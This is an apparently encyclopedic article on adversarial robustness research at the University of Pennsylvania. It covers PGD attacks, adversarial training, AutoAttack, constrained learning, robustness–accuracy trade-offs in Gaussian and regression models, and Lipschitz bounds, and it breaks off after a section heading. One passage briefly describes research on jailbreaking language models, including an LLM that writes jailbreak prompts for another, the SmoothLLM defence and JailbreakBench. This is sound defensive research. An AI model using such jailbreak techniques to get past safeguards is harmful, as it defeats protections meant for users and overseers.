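# Adversarial robustness theory at the University of Pennsylvania: constrained learning, probabilistic robustness and Lipschitz bounds

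## Adversarial examples, robust training and the Penn groups

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The standard example is a neural network that classifies images accurately but gives the wrong label after a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. From 2019 on, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, most of them working with Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, developed a mathematical theory of the problem. They asked how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a model robust, how to prove that small input changes cannot change a network's output much, how to train for robustness without badly harming other aspects of performance, and whether the usual training method optimises the right quantity. Several later studied language models, where the altered input is a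 prompt and the failure is an answer that the model should have refused to give.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each of $K$ classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ compares the scores with the correct label $y$ and is large when the prediction is bad. The goal is to make few errors, but the error on each example jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope for training. Training therefore uses a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class.

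Ideally $\theta$ would minimise the expected loss over every input the model will ever meet. Nobody has access to that distribution, so empirical risk minimisation settles for the average over $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

This works very well on new inputs of the same kind but gives no protection against altered ones. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a Penn dissertation that gathers much of the groups' work, Robey (2024) reports results for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.0% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.01% under a 20-step attack that slightly changed the pixels.

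An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that the model gets wrong although it gets $x$ right and $\delta$ is small. A change counts as small if it belongs to the perturbation set $\Delta$, the set of changes that the attacker may add. Usually $\Delta$ contains every $\delta$ whose norm is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. The common setting for CIFAR-10 is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

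Robust training then replaces the loss at $x$ with the worst loss anywhere in the neighbourhood of $x$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The expectation is the robust risk. The inner maximum represents an attacker who chooses the most damaging $\delta$ for each input after the model is fixed. The outer minimization is a search for the model with the lowest robust risk.

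### Climbing the loss

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a deep network of realistic size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name walks uphill on the loss. One step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)\Big].$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises. Taking only its sign moves every pixel by the same amount $\eta$. If the step takes $\delta$ outside the allowed set, the projection $\Pi_\Delta$ then moves it back in.

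For example, suppose a linear model classifies a two-pixel image correctly whenever $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.32$ is positive. At $x = (0.50, 0.40)$, $s = 0.12$, so the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$ is 0.63. The loss rises as $s$ falls, so the attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second. With a step size of $\eta = 0.02$ and a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on the change to each pixel, the first step gives $\delta = (-0.02, 0.02)$ and $s = 0.02$, and the prediction is still correct. The second step gives $s = -0.08$, and the prediction is wrong. The third step would take $\delta$ to $(-0.06, 0.06)$, but the projection clips it to $(-0.05, 0.05)$, where $s = -0.13$ and the loss is 0.76. Further steps leave $\delta$ unchanged.

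In a linear model, the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so that corner is the worst point in $\Delta$. In a deep network, the signs vary from point to point, and gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that isn't the worst point. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, give a second reason to doubt that it finds the worst point. Modern networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their data, which seems to make the search over $\theta$ easier, but the search over $\delta$ has no such surplus of dimensions.

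Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, run PGD against the current model, then update $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and repeat. Three relatives of this recipe turn up as baselines throughout the literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the one-step version of the attack. With a step of length $\varepsilon$ it would have reached the corner in the two-pixel example at once.
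- TRADES minimises the clean loss plus a fixed multiple of the difference between the model's outputs on $x$ and on $x+\delta$.
- MART adds a similar penalty and gives it more weight on images where the model puts little probability on the correct class.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still tests its add-on defence on top of plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

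Adversarial training is much slower than ordinary training. In Robey's timings, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 28 seconds with ordinary training and 288 seconds with ten-step PGD inside the training loop. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 0.01% to 48.1%, but lowered clean accuracy from 94.0% to 83.8%.

### Tested or proved

Those robust accuracies are empirical. They measure how many test images a network still classifies correctly under one particular attack, and a better attack may lower that number greatly, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. In Robey's results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network trained against FGSM scored 98.1% under FGSM but 13.0% under ten steps of PGD with the same limit on pixel changes.

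A certificate is a proof, for a given model and input, that no $\delta$ in $\Delta$ changes the prediction. In the two-pixel model, moving each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers $s$ by at most $2\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$, so a score of 0.12 cannot turn negative at any radius below 0.024. Deep networks don't allow such a simple calculation. Practical certificates for them use conservative bounds and may fail to cover an image that no attack could break. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound, and the gap between the two can be large. The Penn work on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, concerns certificates. Most of the groups' training methods are evaluated with attacks.

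Researchers commonly measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs and no gradients, which helps against defences that merely make gradients useless. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a reduced version of this test, dropping FAB as too weak to matter and testing on a quarter of the images. Its figures are about half a point above the public ones.

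Those public figures appear on the RobustBench leaderboard. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* explains that the project was needed because, after more than 2,000 papers, it was still unclear which methods worked and which only appeared to. An early edition of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table, from about the end of 2020, supports this. An ordinary network scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 papers ranked just above it, all scoring below 1.5%. The defence from the 2018 paper that made multi-step PGD training standard scored 44.04%, and the leader scored 65.87%. RobustBench also accepts models with proofs of robustness, but it focuses on robustness under attack.

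Robust accuracy has improved slowly since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models in the same CIFAR-10 table, the best at 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90% regardless of data and computing power. In their small study with human volunteers, people's accuracy also levelled off at about 90%, because an attack of size 8/255 on a robust network can change a picture so that it no longer fits its label. The problem lies as much in the definition of robustness as in the models, since perfect robust accuracy is the wrong target if $\Delta$ contains changes that alter what the picture shows.

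Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy robust models lose, which robustness papers seldom measure against an undefended model. The 98 robust models average 87.49% on clean images, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from comparing older architectures with newer ones, and matching each model to an undefended network of similar design narrows it to 7.6 points. More than half of those matches use a related architecture instead of the exact one, but the exact matches alone give a gap of 7.9 points, so the substitution makes little difference.

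### Putting a price on clean loss

Someone has to decide, then, how much clean performance to give up. TRADES leaves the decision to a fixed weight, and nobody knows in advance what clean accuracy a given weight will produce. Robey and Chamon's 2021 paper states the wish directly. It minimises the robust risk subject to a limit $c$ on the clean loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c.$$

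Lagrangian duality is the standard way to handle a constraint like this, and one variable is enough to see how it works. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta\ge 0$, a robust loss of $(\theta-2)^2$, a clean loss of $\theta$, and a limit $c=1$. Left alone, training would choose $\theta=2$ and run up a clean loss of 2, double the allowance. Now drop the hard limit and charge a price $\nu\ge 0$ for each unit of clean loss above it:

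$$L(\theta,\nu) = (\theta-2)^2 + \nu\,(\theta-1).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\nu$ up to 4, the Lagrangian is minimized at $\theta = 2-\nu/2$, where its value is $\nu - \nu^2/4$. This value never exceeds the constrained optimum, because the Lagrangian's penalty term is zero or negative at every $\theta$ that satisfies the constraint. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that maximizes this value. The maximum is at $\nu=2$, which gives $\theta=1$ and a value of 1, the same as the solution to the original problem.

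The dual variable, here 2, is the rate at which the best robust loss falls as the limit on the other loss is loosened from its chosen value. For example, loosening the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best robust loss from 1 to 0.81, a drop of about $2\times0.1$.

An algorithm can find the multiplier $\nu$ iteratively. It starts at $\nu=0$, optimizes $\theta$ for that value, raises $\nu$ by the amount by which the clean loss exceeds its limit, and repeats. In the example, $\nu$ goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. A penalty method in effect keeps $\nu$ fixed, and fixing it at 1 would leave the clean loss at 1.5, well over the limit. Robey and colleagues similarly alternate between updating a network's parameters and updating $\nu$.

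The two problems give the same answer here because both losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. But a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the dual value can be lower than the true optimum. Much of the theory of constrained learning bounds this gap.

### Who did the work, and in what order

Hassani and Pappas, professors in Penn's Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering, supervised Robey's dissertation. Their regular collaborators include Alejandro Ribeiro, also at Penn, the statistician Edgar Dobriban, and Mahyar Fazlyab, whom Robey thanks as a postdoctoral mentor. Luiz Chamon, by then at the University of California, Berkeley, shared the proofs of the 2021 paper with Robey. Robey received his doctorate in August 2024 and moved to Carnegie Mellon University to work with J. Zico Kolter. His CV lists that position, and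 a consulting post at the AI security start-up Gray Swan, as running from September 2024 to May 2026.

The Lipschitz bounds came first, in 2019, followed by exact analyses of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in simple models in 2020, constrained learning in 2021, and probabilistic robustness in 2022. Probabilistic robustness lets a classifier fail on a small share of perturbations. A 2023 paper argues that attacker and defender should optimise different losses. According to Robey's biography, it won the best-paper award at a workshop of that year's ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. SmoothLLM, also from 2023, was the groups' first defence for language models. It targets jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a safety-tuned model produce content it was trained to refuse.

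Robey's dissertation, which went online in 2025, is the groups' own account of how these pieces connect. It has one large omission, as neither the 2019 bounds nor the 2020 trade-off analyses have a chapter. Its three parts are organized by what changes between training and use. Part one covers small perturbations. Part two covers shifts in the data, such as new lighting or images from a different source, and the mathematics from part one clearly carries over. One chapter describes how to train for unseen conditions by solving a constrained problem with dual variables. Another describes how to train for good performance in most conditions instead of the worst one, as probabilistic robustness does for changes to pixels.

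Part three, on jailbreaks, still studies adversarial attacks but uses mostly different tools. It contains an attack in which one language model writes prompts to jailbreak another; SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters copies of a prompt and combines the answers; and a benchmark called JailbreakBench. The link to the earlier work is more visible in the co-authors than in the use of duality theory. Robey's list of papers shows Dobriban, Hassani and Pappas as co-authors of the attack, and Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the creators of RobustBench, as a co-author of JailbreakBench.

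## How much accuracy robustness costs in models that can be solved exactly

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Robey's CIFAR-10 network by about ten points. The drop could mean that no classifier does well on both clean and attacked images, or that one exists and training fails to find it. Experiments make it hard to tell which, because nobody can compute the best possible classifier for photographs. For data from simple probability distributions, mathematicians can write down both the most accurate classifier and the most robust one and compare them.

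### Two Gaussian classes

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study points drawn from two overlapping clouds. A share $\pi$ of the points has label $y=+1$ and the rest have label $y=-1$. Each point is $x = y\mu + \text{noise}$, with independent standard normal noise in every coordinate, so the clouds are round and centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$.

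The Bayes rule, which makes the fewest errors on clean data, picks the label that is more probable given $x$:

$$\hat y(x) = \mathrm{sign}\big(x\cdot\mu - q/2\big), \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

In other words, project $x$ onto the line through the two centres and predict $+1$ if it lies beyond the threshold $q/(2\|\mu\|)$.

Now let an attacker move each point by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$. Only movement along that line affects a threshold rule, so the attacker pushes positive points a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the negative side and negative points the other way. The errors are the same as if the centres had moved inwards, from $\|\mu\|$ to $\|\mu\|-\varepsilon$. The best robust rule is therefore the Bayes rule for the closer pair of clouds:

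$$\hat y_{\text{rob}}(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(x\cdot\mu\,\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|\big) - q/2\Big), \qquad \varepsilon<\|\mu\|.$$

Its threshold along the line is $q/(2(\|\mu\|-\varepsilon))$.

If the two classes are equally common, $q=0$ and both thresholds are zero. The two rules are then identical, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Attacks still increase the error. With $\|\mu\|=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the shared rule misclassifies 2.3% of clean points, and its robust error, the share of points misclassified under the worst allowed perturbation, is 15.9%. No other rule has a lower clean error or a lower robust error.

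When the classes are unequal in size, the standard and robust rules differ. As the clouds move closer together, a point's position carries less information about its label, so the class shares should count for more. Suppose $\|\mu\|=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$ as before, but only 10% of points are positive. Then $q=\ln 9\approx 2.20$, and the threshold rises from 0.55 under the standard rule to 1.10 under the robust rule.

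| | Bayes rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold along $\mu$ | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Clean error, all points | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Clean error, rare class | 7.3% | 18.4% |
| Robust error, all points | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| Robust error, rare class | 32.6% | 53.9% |

All the lost accuracy is on the rare class. Even under attack, the robust rule makes more mistakes on this class than the Bayes rule does. Its overall error under attack is lower only because it makes fewer mistakes on the common class, which contains nine in ten points. As $\varepsilon$ approaches $\|\mu\|$, the threshold goes to infinity and the rule labels every point negative.

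Each threshold between 0.55 and 1.10 gives a different tradeoff between clean and robust error, and the increase in clean error for a given reduction in robust error varies a lot across this range. A threshold of 0.70 raises clean error from 1.22% to 1.28% and lowers robust error from 8.7% to 7.8%. This achieves about half of the possible reduction in robust error with a twelfth of the clean error increase that the full reduction requires. Limiting clean loss, as in Robey and Chamon's constrained problem, amounts to choosing one of these tradeoffs.

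Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape the trade-off, not even a deep network with a more intricate boundary. More data, more computing power or a better training method would therefore not remove it. In the region where a classifier predicts $-1$, positive points are errors, and under attack so are positive points within $\varepsilon$ of that region. Among all regions that contain a given share of a Gaussian cloud, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least when its boundary moves outwards by $\varepsilon$. Swapping the region for a half-space with the same share of positive points therefore leaves the clean errors on that class unchanged and cannot raise the robust ones. The same swap works for the region where the classifier predicts $+1$. The two half-spaces together cover all of space, and trimming their overlap leaves a threshold rule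 whose clean and robust errors are no higher than the original classifier's.

This result depends on requiring the classifier to withstand every perturbation. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier allowed to fail on a small share of perturbations can match the Bayes rule's performance on clean data in high dimensions.

### Where balance stops helping

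Class imbalance does not fully explain the accuracy lost to robustness, even in the Gaussian model. Collecting more examples of a rare class, which is often possible, may therefore not eliminate the loss.

Dobriban and colleagues also solve a case with three classes along a line, considering only classifiers that split the line at two thresholds and assign the strip between them to the middle class. If the strip is narrower than $2\varepsilon$, an attacker can push any point in it over an edge, so the classifier does better if it never predicts the middle class. As the class proportions change gradually, the best robust classifier can jump from a wide strip to no strip.

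Two equally common classes have no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but three can. With three equally common classes at $-2$, $0$ and $2$, unit variance and $\varepsilon=0.9$, the Bayes rule has thresholds at $\pm1$, a clean error of 21% and a robust error of 61%. Ignoring the middle class and splitting the line at zero lowers the robust error to 42% but raises the clean error to 35%, because every point from the middle class is now misclassified.

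The choice of norm also matters. Against the $\ell_\infty$ attacks that image benchmarks mostly use, the best robust linear rule for two classes moves each coordinate of $\mu$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and gives zero weight to any coordinate smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, even though these weak coordinates are useful on clean data.

Suppose that two equally common classes have means of $\pm2$ in one coordinate and $\pm0.2$ in each of 100 others, and that $\varepsilon=0.2$. The Bayes rule uses every coordinate and has a clean error of 0.23%, because the 100 weak coordinates together are as informative as the strong one. An attacker can cancel the signal in each weak coordinate, and the Bayes rule's robust error is 10.2%. The robust rule uses only the first coordinate. Its robust error is 3.6%, but its clean error is 2.3%, ten times that of the Bayes rule. CIFAR-10 has equally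 many images in each class, so the loss of weak features is a better candidate than class imbalance for explaining the accuracy that robust networks lose on it.

### Linear regression

When a model predicts a number instead of a label, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness returns, even for Euclidean attacks. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) assumes that $y = x\cdot\theta_0 + \text{noise}$, where $x$ has $p$ independent standard normal coordinates and the noise has variance $\sigma_0^2$. The learner predicts $x\cdot\theta$, and its loss is the squared error.

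Here the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Write $r = y - x\cdot\theta$ for the error on the clean input. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ changes the error to $r - \delta\cdot\theta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\delta\cdot\theta$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. The attacker wants to push $r$ further from zero and so chooses $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\theta/\|\theta\|$, which gives

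$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)\cdot\theta\big)^2 = \big(|y-x\cdot\theta| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

For example, if the clean error is 1, $\|\theta\|=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attack raises the squared error from 1 to $1.5^2=2.25$.

Averaging over new data is now straightforward. The error $r$ is normal with mean zero and variance $s^2 = \sigma_0^2 + \|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, so the clean risk is $s^2$ and the robust risk is

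$$s^2 + 2\kappa\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|\,s + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\kappa\approx0.80$ is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The true coefficients $\theta_0$ minimise the clean risk. The extra terms grow with $\|\theta\|$, so a robust learner prefers smaller coefficients. Javanmard and colleagues show that every optimal compromise has the form $\theta_0/(1+\gamma)$, the true coefficients shrunk by a common factor.

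With $\|\theta_0\|=1$, $\sigma_0=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, shrinking the coefficients to about 52% of their true size minimizes the robust risk, lowering it from 2.05 to 1.76, but raises the clean risk from 1.00 to 1.23. Halving every weight in regression halves the prediction, whereas with two balanced Gaussian classes it doesn't change accuracy because the sign of the score stays the same.

These formulas describe the best possible performance with unlimited data. A learner with only $n$ examples has to estimate $\theta_0$, and adversarial training then also reduces overfitting, because the term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ in the loss penalises large coefficients much as ordinary regularisation does. Javanmard and colleagues find that when there are fewer examples than coefficients, training with a small or moderate $\varepsilon$ lowers the clean risk as well as the robust one. This benefit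 shrinks with more data. At ten examples per coefficient ($n/p=10$), the clean risk is almost flat near $\varepsilon=0$ and then rises quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. As $n/p$ goes to infinity, adversarial training reaches the optimal trade-off curve if the training radius is chosen suitably. That radius need not equal the radius of the attack at test time.

So a small experiment can suggest that robustness and accuracy go together, and a larger one on the same problem can suggest the opposite, without either being wrong.

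Getting exact answers at finite $n/p$ requires more advanced mathematics. The training loss depends on an $n\times p$ matrix of random inputs. The Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem makes it possible to replace that matrix with two random vectors, and further steps reduce the problem to an optimisation over five numbers. With 1,000 coefficients, the results of gradient descent on simulated data are already close to the predicted curves.

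### More parameters than data

In linear regression, the number of parameters equals the number of inputs, so the theory can't be used to tell whether a bigger model helps on a fixed problem. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) vary the two numbers separately with a random features model, a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the $N$ outgoing weights. The labels are still a linear function of $d$ inputs plus noise, and the attacks are still Euclidean.

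Without an attacker, the model shows double descent. Test error peaks when the model has about as many parameters as there are examples, $n$, then falls again as the model grows, and is lowest for an infinitely large model. This pattern is a standard justification for very large networks.

With three examples per input and noiseless labels, robust risk under attacks of size $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5 is lowest at a finite model size with more parameters than examples, and growing the model further increases that risk. Hassani and Javanmard also report a setting, with a weak attack of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 100 or more examples per input, where robust risk rises with model size over the whole range. For $\varepsilon\ge1$, adversarial training gives a larger robust risk than a model that always predicts zero, at every size they plot. Training could have produced the zero model by setting every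 outgoing weight to zero, but it produced weights that do better on attacked training examples and worse on new ones.

The attacker in that last case is very strong, because a radius of 1 is enough to shift the noiseless part of the label by a full standard deviation. The results for small $\varepsilon$ are more relevant to practice. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples match the predicted curves closely.

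Other theorists have reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They show that a model needs many parameters to fit its training data exactly and still have an output that changes slowly with its input. For certain data distributions, the Lipschitz constant of a model with an exact fit must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd/N}$. Hassani and Javanmard answer that a robust model may not need to fit its training data exactly. A smaller model that misses some training points can still have a small Lipschitz constant. Both theorems can hold, and the remaining question is whether an exact fit is worth having.

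It is unclear how far this warning applies to deep networks, because a random features model can't learn its hidden layer and its task here is to imitate a linear function. Evidence from CIFAR-10 partly supports the warning. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. Their own 79-million-parameter model, trained with the same budget, beat it by about one point under AutoAttack. But their best result came from a larger network trained on correspondingly more data.

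### Are image classes far enough apart?

Gaussian classes overlap everywhere, so some points near the middle are ambiguous even without an attack. Photographs of cats and trucks may not overlap in this way. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy on real images, because the classes are far apart compared with the size of the attack.

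They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest distance within the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. The usual attack radius is 8/255, or 0.031, so two images of different classes could both move by the full radius and still be well apart. The smallest training distance on MNIST is 0.737, compared with a radius of 0.1. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it is 0.094, compared with a radius of 0.031, after removing three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

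If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $\mathcal X_i$ be the set of all inputs of class $i$ and define

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X_i).$$

The classifier predicts the class with the smallest $f_i$. For an input $x$ of class $y$, $f_y(x)=0$ and every other $f_i(x)$ is at least 2. Moving $x$ by less than $r$ changes its distance to any set by less than $r$, so each $f_i$ changes by less than 1. The value for the correct class stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the prediction doesn't change. For CIFAR-10, the measured distances would allow $r=0.106$, more than three times the standard attack radius.

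This does not contradict the Gaussian theorem, because Gaussian classes have no gap between them. Dobriban and colleagues note that cutting off the tails to create a gap would cause large test error. Yang and colleagues, in turn, object that a well-known trade-off example by Tsipras and colleagues also uses overlapping Gaussians and needs perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class means. Both sides have proved results for the kind of data they assume, so they disagree about which kind photographs resemble.

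Yang and colleagues concede that these distances, which come from a finite sample, don't establish perfect robustness on the full distribution. Close pairs of images from different classes might exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. The proof also uses a classifier defined using the whole set $\mathcal X_i$, including images nobody has collected. A test image that is at least 0.220 from every training image of the wrong class may be just as far from every training image of the right class, so this separation doesn't determine its label.

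In their human study, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack and asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong prediction as the network. These attacks moved each pixel value by at most 8/255 (about 0.03), although the nearest real photographs of different classes are at least 0.2 apart. A classifier of the kind that Yang and colleagues construct would still have to give the invalid images their original labels, so it would be robust by definition but disagree with what people see. The raters were all members of the research team, so the exact count deserves some caution, although the examples themselves are harder to dismiss.

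The existence of an accurate, robust classifier also doesn't guarantee that training will find one. Yang and colleagues trained networks by several methods and found that they were robust on the training images but much less so on new ones. Under a ten-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of its training images and 43.5% of the test images. Without the attack, its accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on the test images.

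They then added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly disables parts of the network during training. Under the same attack, the accuracy of TRADES with a strong penalty rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly. On SVHN, TRADES with a weaker penalty improved from 54.4% to 62.4%, and its clean accuracy rose by about two points. Dropout also raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but did not improve its robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) later reached a similar conclusion, that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

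If poor generalisation causes much of the loss in accuracy, more training data should raise clean and robust accuracy together. Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 fits this pattern.

### How far CIFAR-10 models have come

A 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, trained with extra unlabelled images, has a robust accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=8/255$, according to RobustBench. Later groups trained on millions of synthetic images from generative models, and the record rose to 70.69% and then 71.07%. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million training samples to reach 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The leader in Bunzel's 2026 count has a robust accuracy of 75.28% but is no more accurate on clean images than the 2024 model.

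Both models have clean accuracy about ten points higher than the adversarially trained network in Yang and colleagues' 2020 experiments. Their robust accuracy is higher by a wider margin, even though AutoAttack is the harder test. So much of the clean accuracy that early robust models lost could be recovered, as Yang and colleagues had argued.

To arrive at their predicted ceiling near 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with

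$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms vanish as the network and its training set grow. The constant $E$ remains. It depends on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, but the fits put it well above zero even for perfect synthetic data. That constant produces the ceiling.

With good synthetic data, the most efficient plan is to grow $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. Even then, matching human performance would take an estimated $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the study's best model needed. Removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark raises the same network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% without further training, and raises the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The human figures assume that people would correctly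 classify every attacked image that the network got right, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people.

The ceiling is extrapolated from WideResNets, one family of image classifiers, all trained with the TRADES loss on one dataset. A better architecture or training method could follow a different curve, so the ceiling isn't a lower bound on error of the kind Dobriban and colleagues prove for Gaussians.

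## Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant with a semidefinite program

The CIFAR-10 records measure robustness under attack. A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant gives certificates instead. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{for all inputs } x,\,x',$$

with Euclidean length on both sides. If $L=5$ and an attacker moves an image by 0.1, the vector of class scores moves by at most 0.5. That cannot change the prediction if the correct class is far enough ahead. Any number above the true constant also gives a valid guarantee, but a weaker one, because doubling the number halves the size of the attacks it rules out.

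Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, a method for computing tighter upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant. They also had a use outside classification in mind, for neural networks that control machines. The Lipschitz constant of such a network limits how much its output can change when the sensor readings change, and engineers can use that limit to prove that the feedback loop is stable.

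### Exact constants and products of norms

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With one hidden layer, such a network has the form

$$f(x) = W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_0x+b_0)+b_1.$$

Near almost any input, each hidden unit is either on or off, and the network acts as the linear map $W_1DW_0$. Here $D$ is diagonal, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of $W_1DW_0$ over the on/off patterns that some input produces.

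A hundred hidden units have about $10^{30}$ conceivable patterns. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. Exact methods exist for small cases. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) describes one, LipMIP, which uses integer programming to find the exact constant of a ReLU network over a limited region of inputs.

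The usual shortcut is to multiply the spectral norms of the weight matrices. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so each layer stretches a change in its input by at most the norm of its matrix, and the whole network by at most the product of these norms. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xue, Lindemann and colleagues computed this product in less than 0.1 seconds for each of their test networks, which had up to 50 layers.

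But the product can be far too large. The function $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is a network with two hidden units and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its incoming weights form the column $(1,-1)$ and its outgoing weights form the row $(1,1)$. Each has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. The product would be right if the first matrix sent changes in the direction that the second stretches most, but it sends every change along $(1,-1)$, which the second cancels.

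The error grows with depth. Taking the absolute value ten times in a row still gives $|x|$, but the norms of that ten-layer network multiply to 1,024.

### Turning an activation function into an inequality

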